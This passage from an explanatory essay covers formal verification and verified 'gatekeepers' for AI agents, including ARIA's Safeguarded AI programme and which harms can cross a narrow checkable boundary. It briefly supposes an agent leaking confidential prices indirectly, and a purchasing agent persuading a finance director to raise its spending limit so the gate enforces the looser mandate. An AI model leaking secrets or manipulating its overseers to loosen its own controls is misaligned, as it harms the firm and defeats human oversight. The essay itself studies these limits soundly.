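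This answer is good for machines that people design but much weaker for human bodies, because knowing the laws that govern every particle doesn't give us a usable model of an infection, and nobody has found a simple conserved quantity that separates harmless viruses from dangerous ones. Omohundro accepts that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict. His immediate aim is to protect computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attacks by AI, which is a narrower goal than some critics assume.

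Ammann concedes part of the objection. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, she writes, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare events in the world with the model's predictions. A monitor could have warned the purchasing firm when its bank statement showed a second €500 payment. She also treats Dickson's question of whether a proof describes the machine in front of the buyer as an open research problem.

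Tegmark's prediction that AI would transform the search for proofs has come true. Anthropic's models have written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Philipp estimates, from a single comparison with a junior developer, that his agents needed 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but he had doubts about modelling the world. Neither result addresses those doubts, because neither required a model of anything physical.

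### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple launched. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

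By May 2026 the plan had changed. Ammann writes that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first area of application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains a technical adviser.

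ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical equipment. Projects from the first phase continue, including one on medicine supply chains, and the thesis still lists power grids and clinical trials as eventual uses. In the new call, ARIA asked teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it doesn't show that modelling physical systems failed. But the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, will now produce less evidence about physical systems than its founders planned. In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* (January 2026), Dalrymple says that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing is to control and limit the damage.

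### How much harm crosses a narrow boundary?

Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro agree on more than the titles of their talks suggest. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one safety method among several, and Omohundro does not expect to predict everything a neural network will do. They disagree about how much serious harm has to pass through some narrow point where people can describe it exactly. If most of it does, verified gates at those points could prevent most disasters without a model of the whole world. Otherwise, the main dangers could remain even if every gate worked perfectly.

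The answer differs a great deal between kinds of harm.

| Harm | Is there a narrow boundary? | Can a rule describe the harm exactly there? |
|---|---|---|
| An excessive payment | Yes, if the agent has no other way to pay | Yes, as an amount |
| A leaked file | Yes, if all messages pass through one gate | Only by restricting more than leaks |
| A biological hazard | Partly, at the machines that make DNA | For known hazards, but not for new ones |
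| Harmful persuasion | Yes, for the text | No |

Payments are the best case for Tegmark and Omohundro, but even there the model has to include what payment companies do in practice. Some card payments go through for only part of the amount. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a payment program that didn't handle this case. A model checker predicted that the program would mark such orders as fully paid, and it did so in test runs against a simulation of the payment company's system, recording charges of $16.80 for orders of $21.80. The model checker could find the fault only because its model included partial payments as well as complete successes and failures.

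The rule "send nothing outside the firm after opening this file" is an exact way to protect a confidential file, but it also blocks harmless messages. If the agent has to read confidential prices and write to suppliers on the same day, the firm needs a rule about what the messages reveal. An agent can reveal a price without copying it, for example by telling supplier B that an offer of €170 would be just low enough to win the order. Programs can also leak secrets through how long they take to run. Philipp had to test for this separately because his proofs did not cover timing.

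The two sides disagree most clearly about biological hazards. Hatfield-Dodds understands Tegmark and Omohundro to want synthesis machines that prove each piece of DNA safe for humans, and says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters also describe a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This is much more realistic because the machine could check each order against a list, as the purchasing gate does with suppliers, but the proof would cover only what experts had put on the list.

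A stricter machine would make only sequences that experts had already approved. This would also stop unknown hazards, as long as the experts were right, but it would block much new research. Either rule works only where people use machines that enforce it, and Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older equipment remains vulnerable. This limit depends partly on policy, because governments could reduce it by requiring the check on every machine, regardless of what biologists can model.

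Persuasion can't be checked this way, even if everything the agent writes passes through one gate, because the harm depends on who reads it, what they believe and what they do next. The same sentence, "Supplier B is about to go bankrupt", could be a useful warning or a ruinous lie. A gate can limit how many people an agent writes to, but one reader may be enough to do harm. If the purchasing agent convinces the finance director that the firm needs a monthly limit of €20,000, she can sign a new mandate, which the gate will enforce as reliably as the old one.
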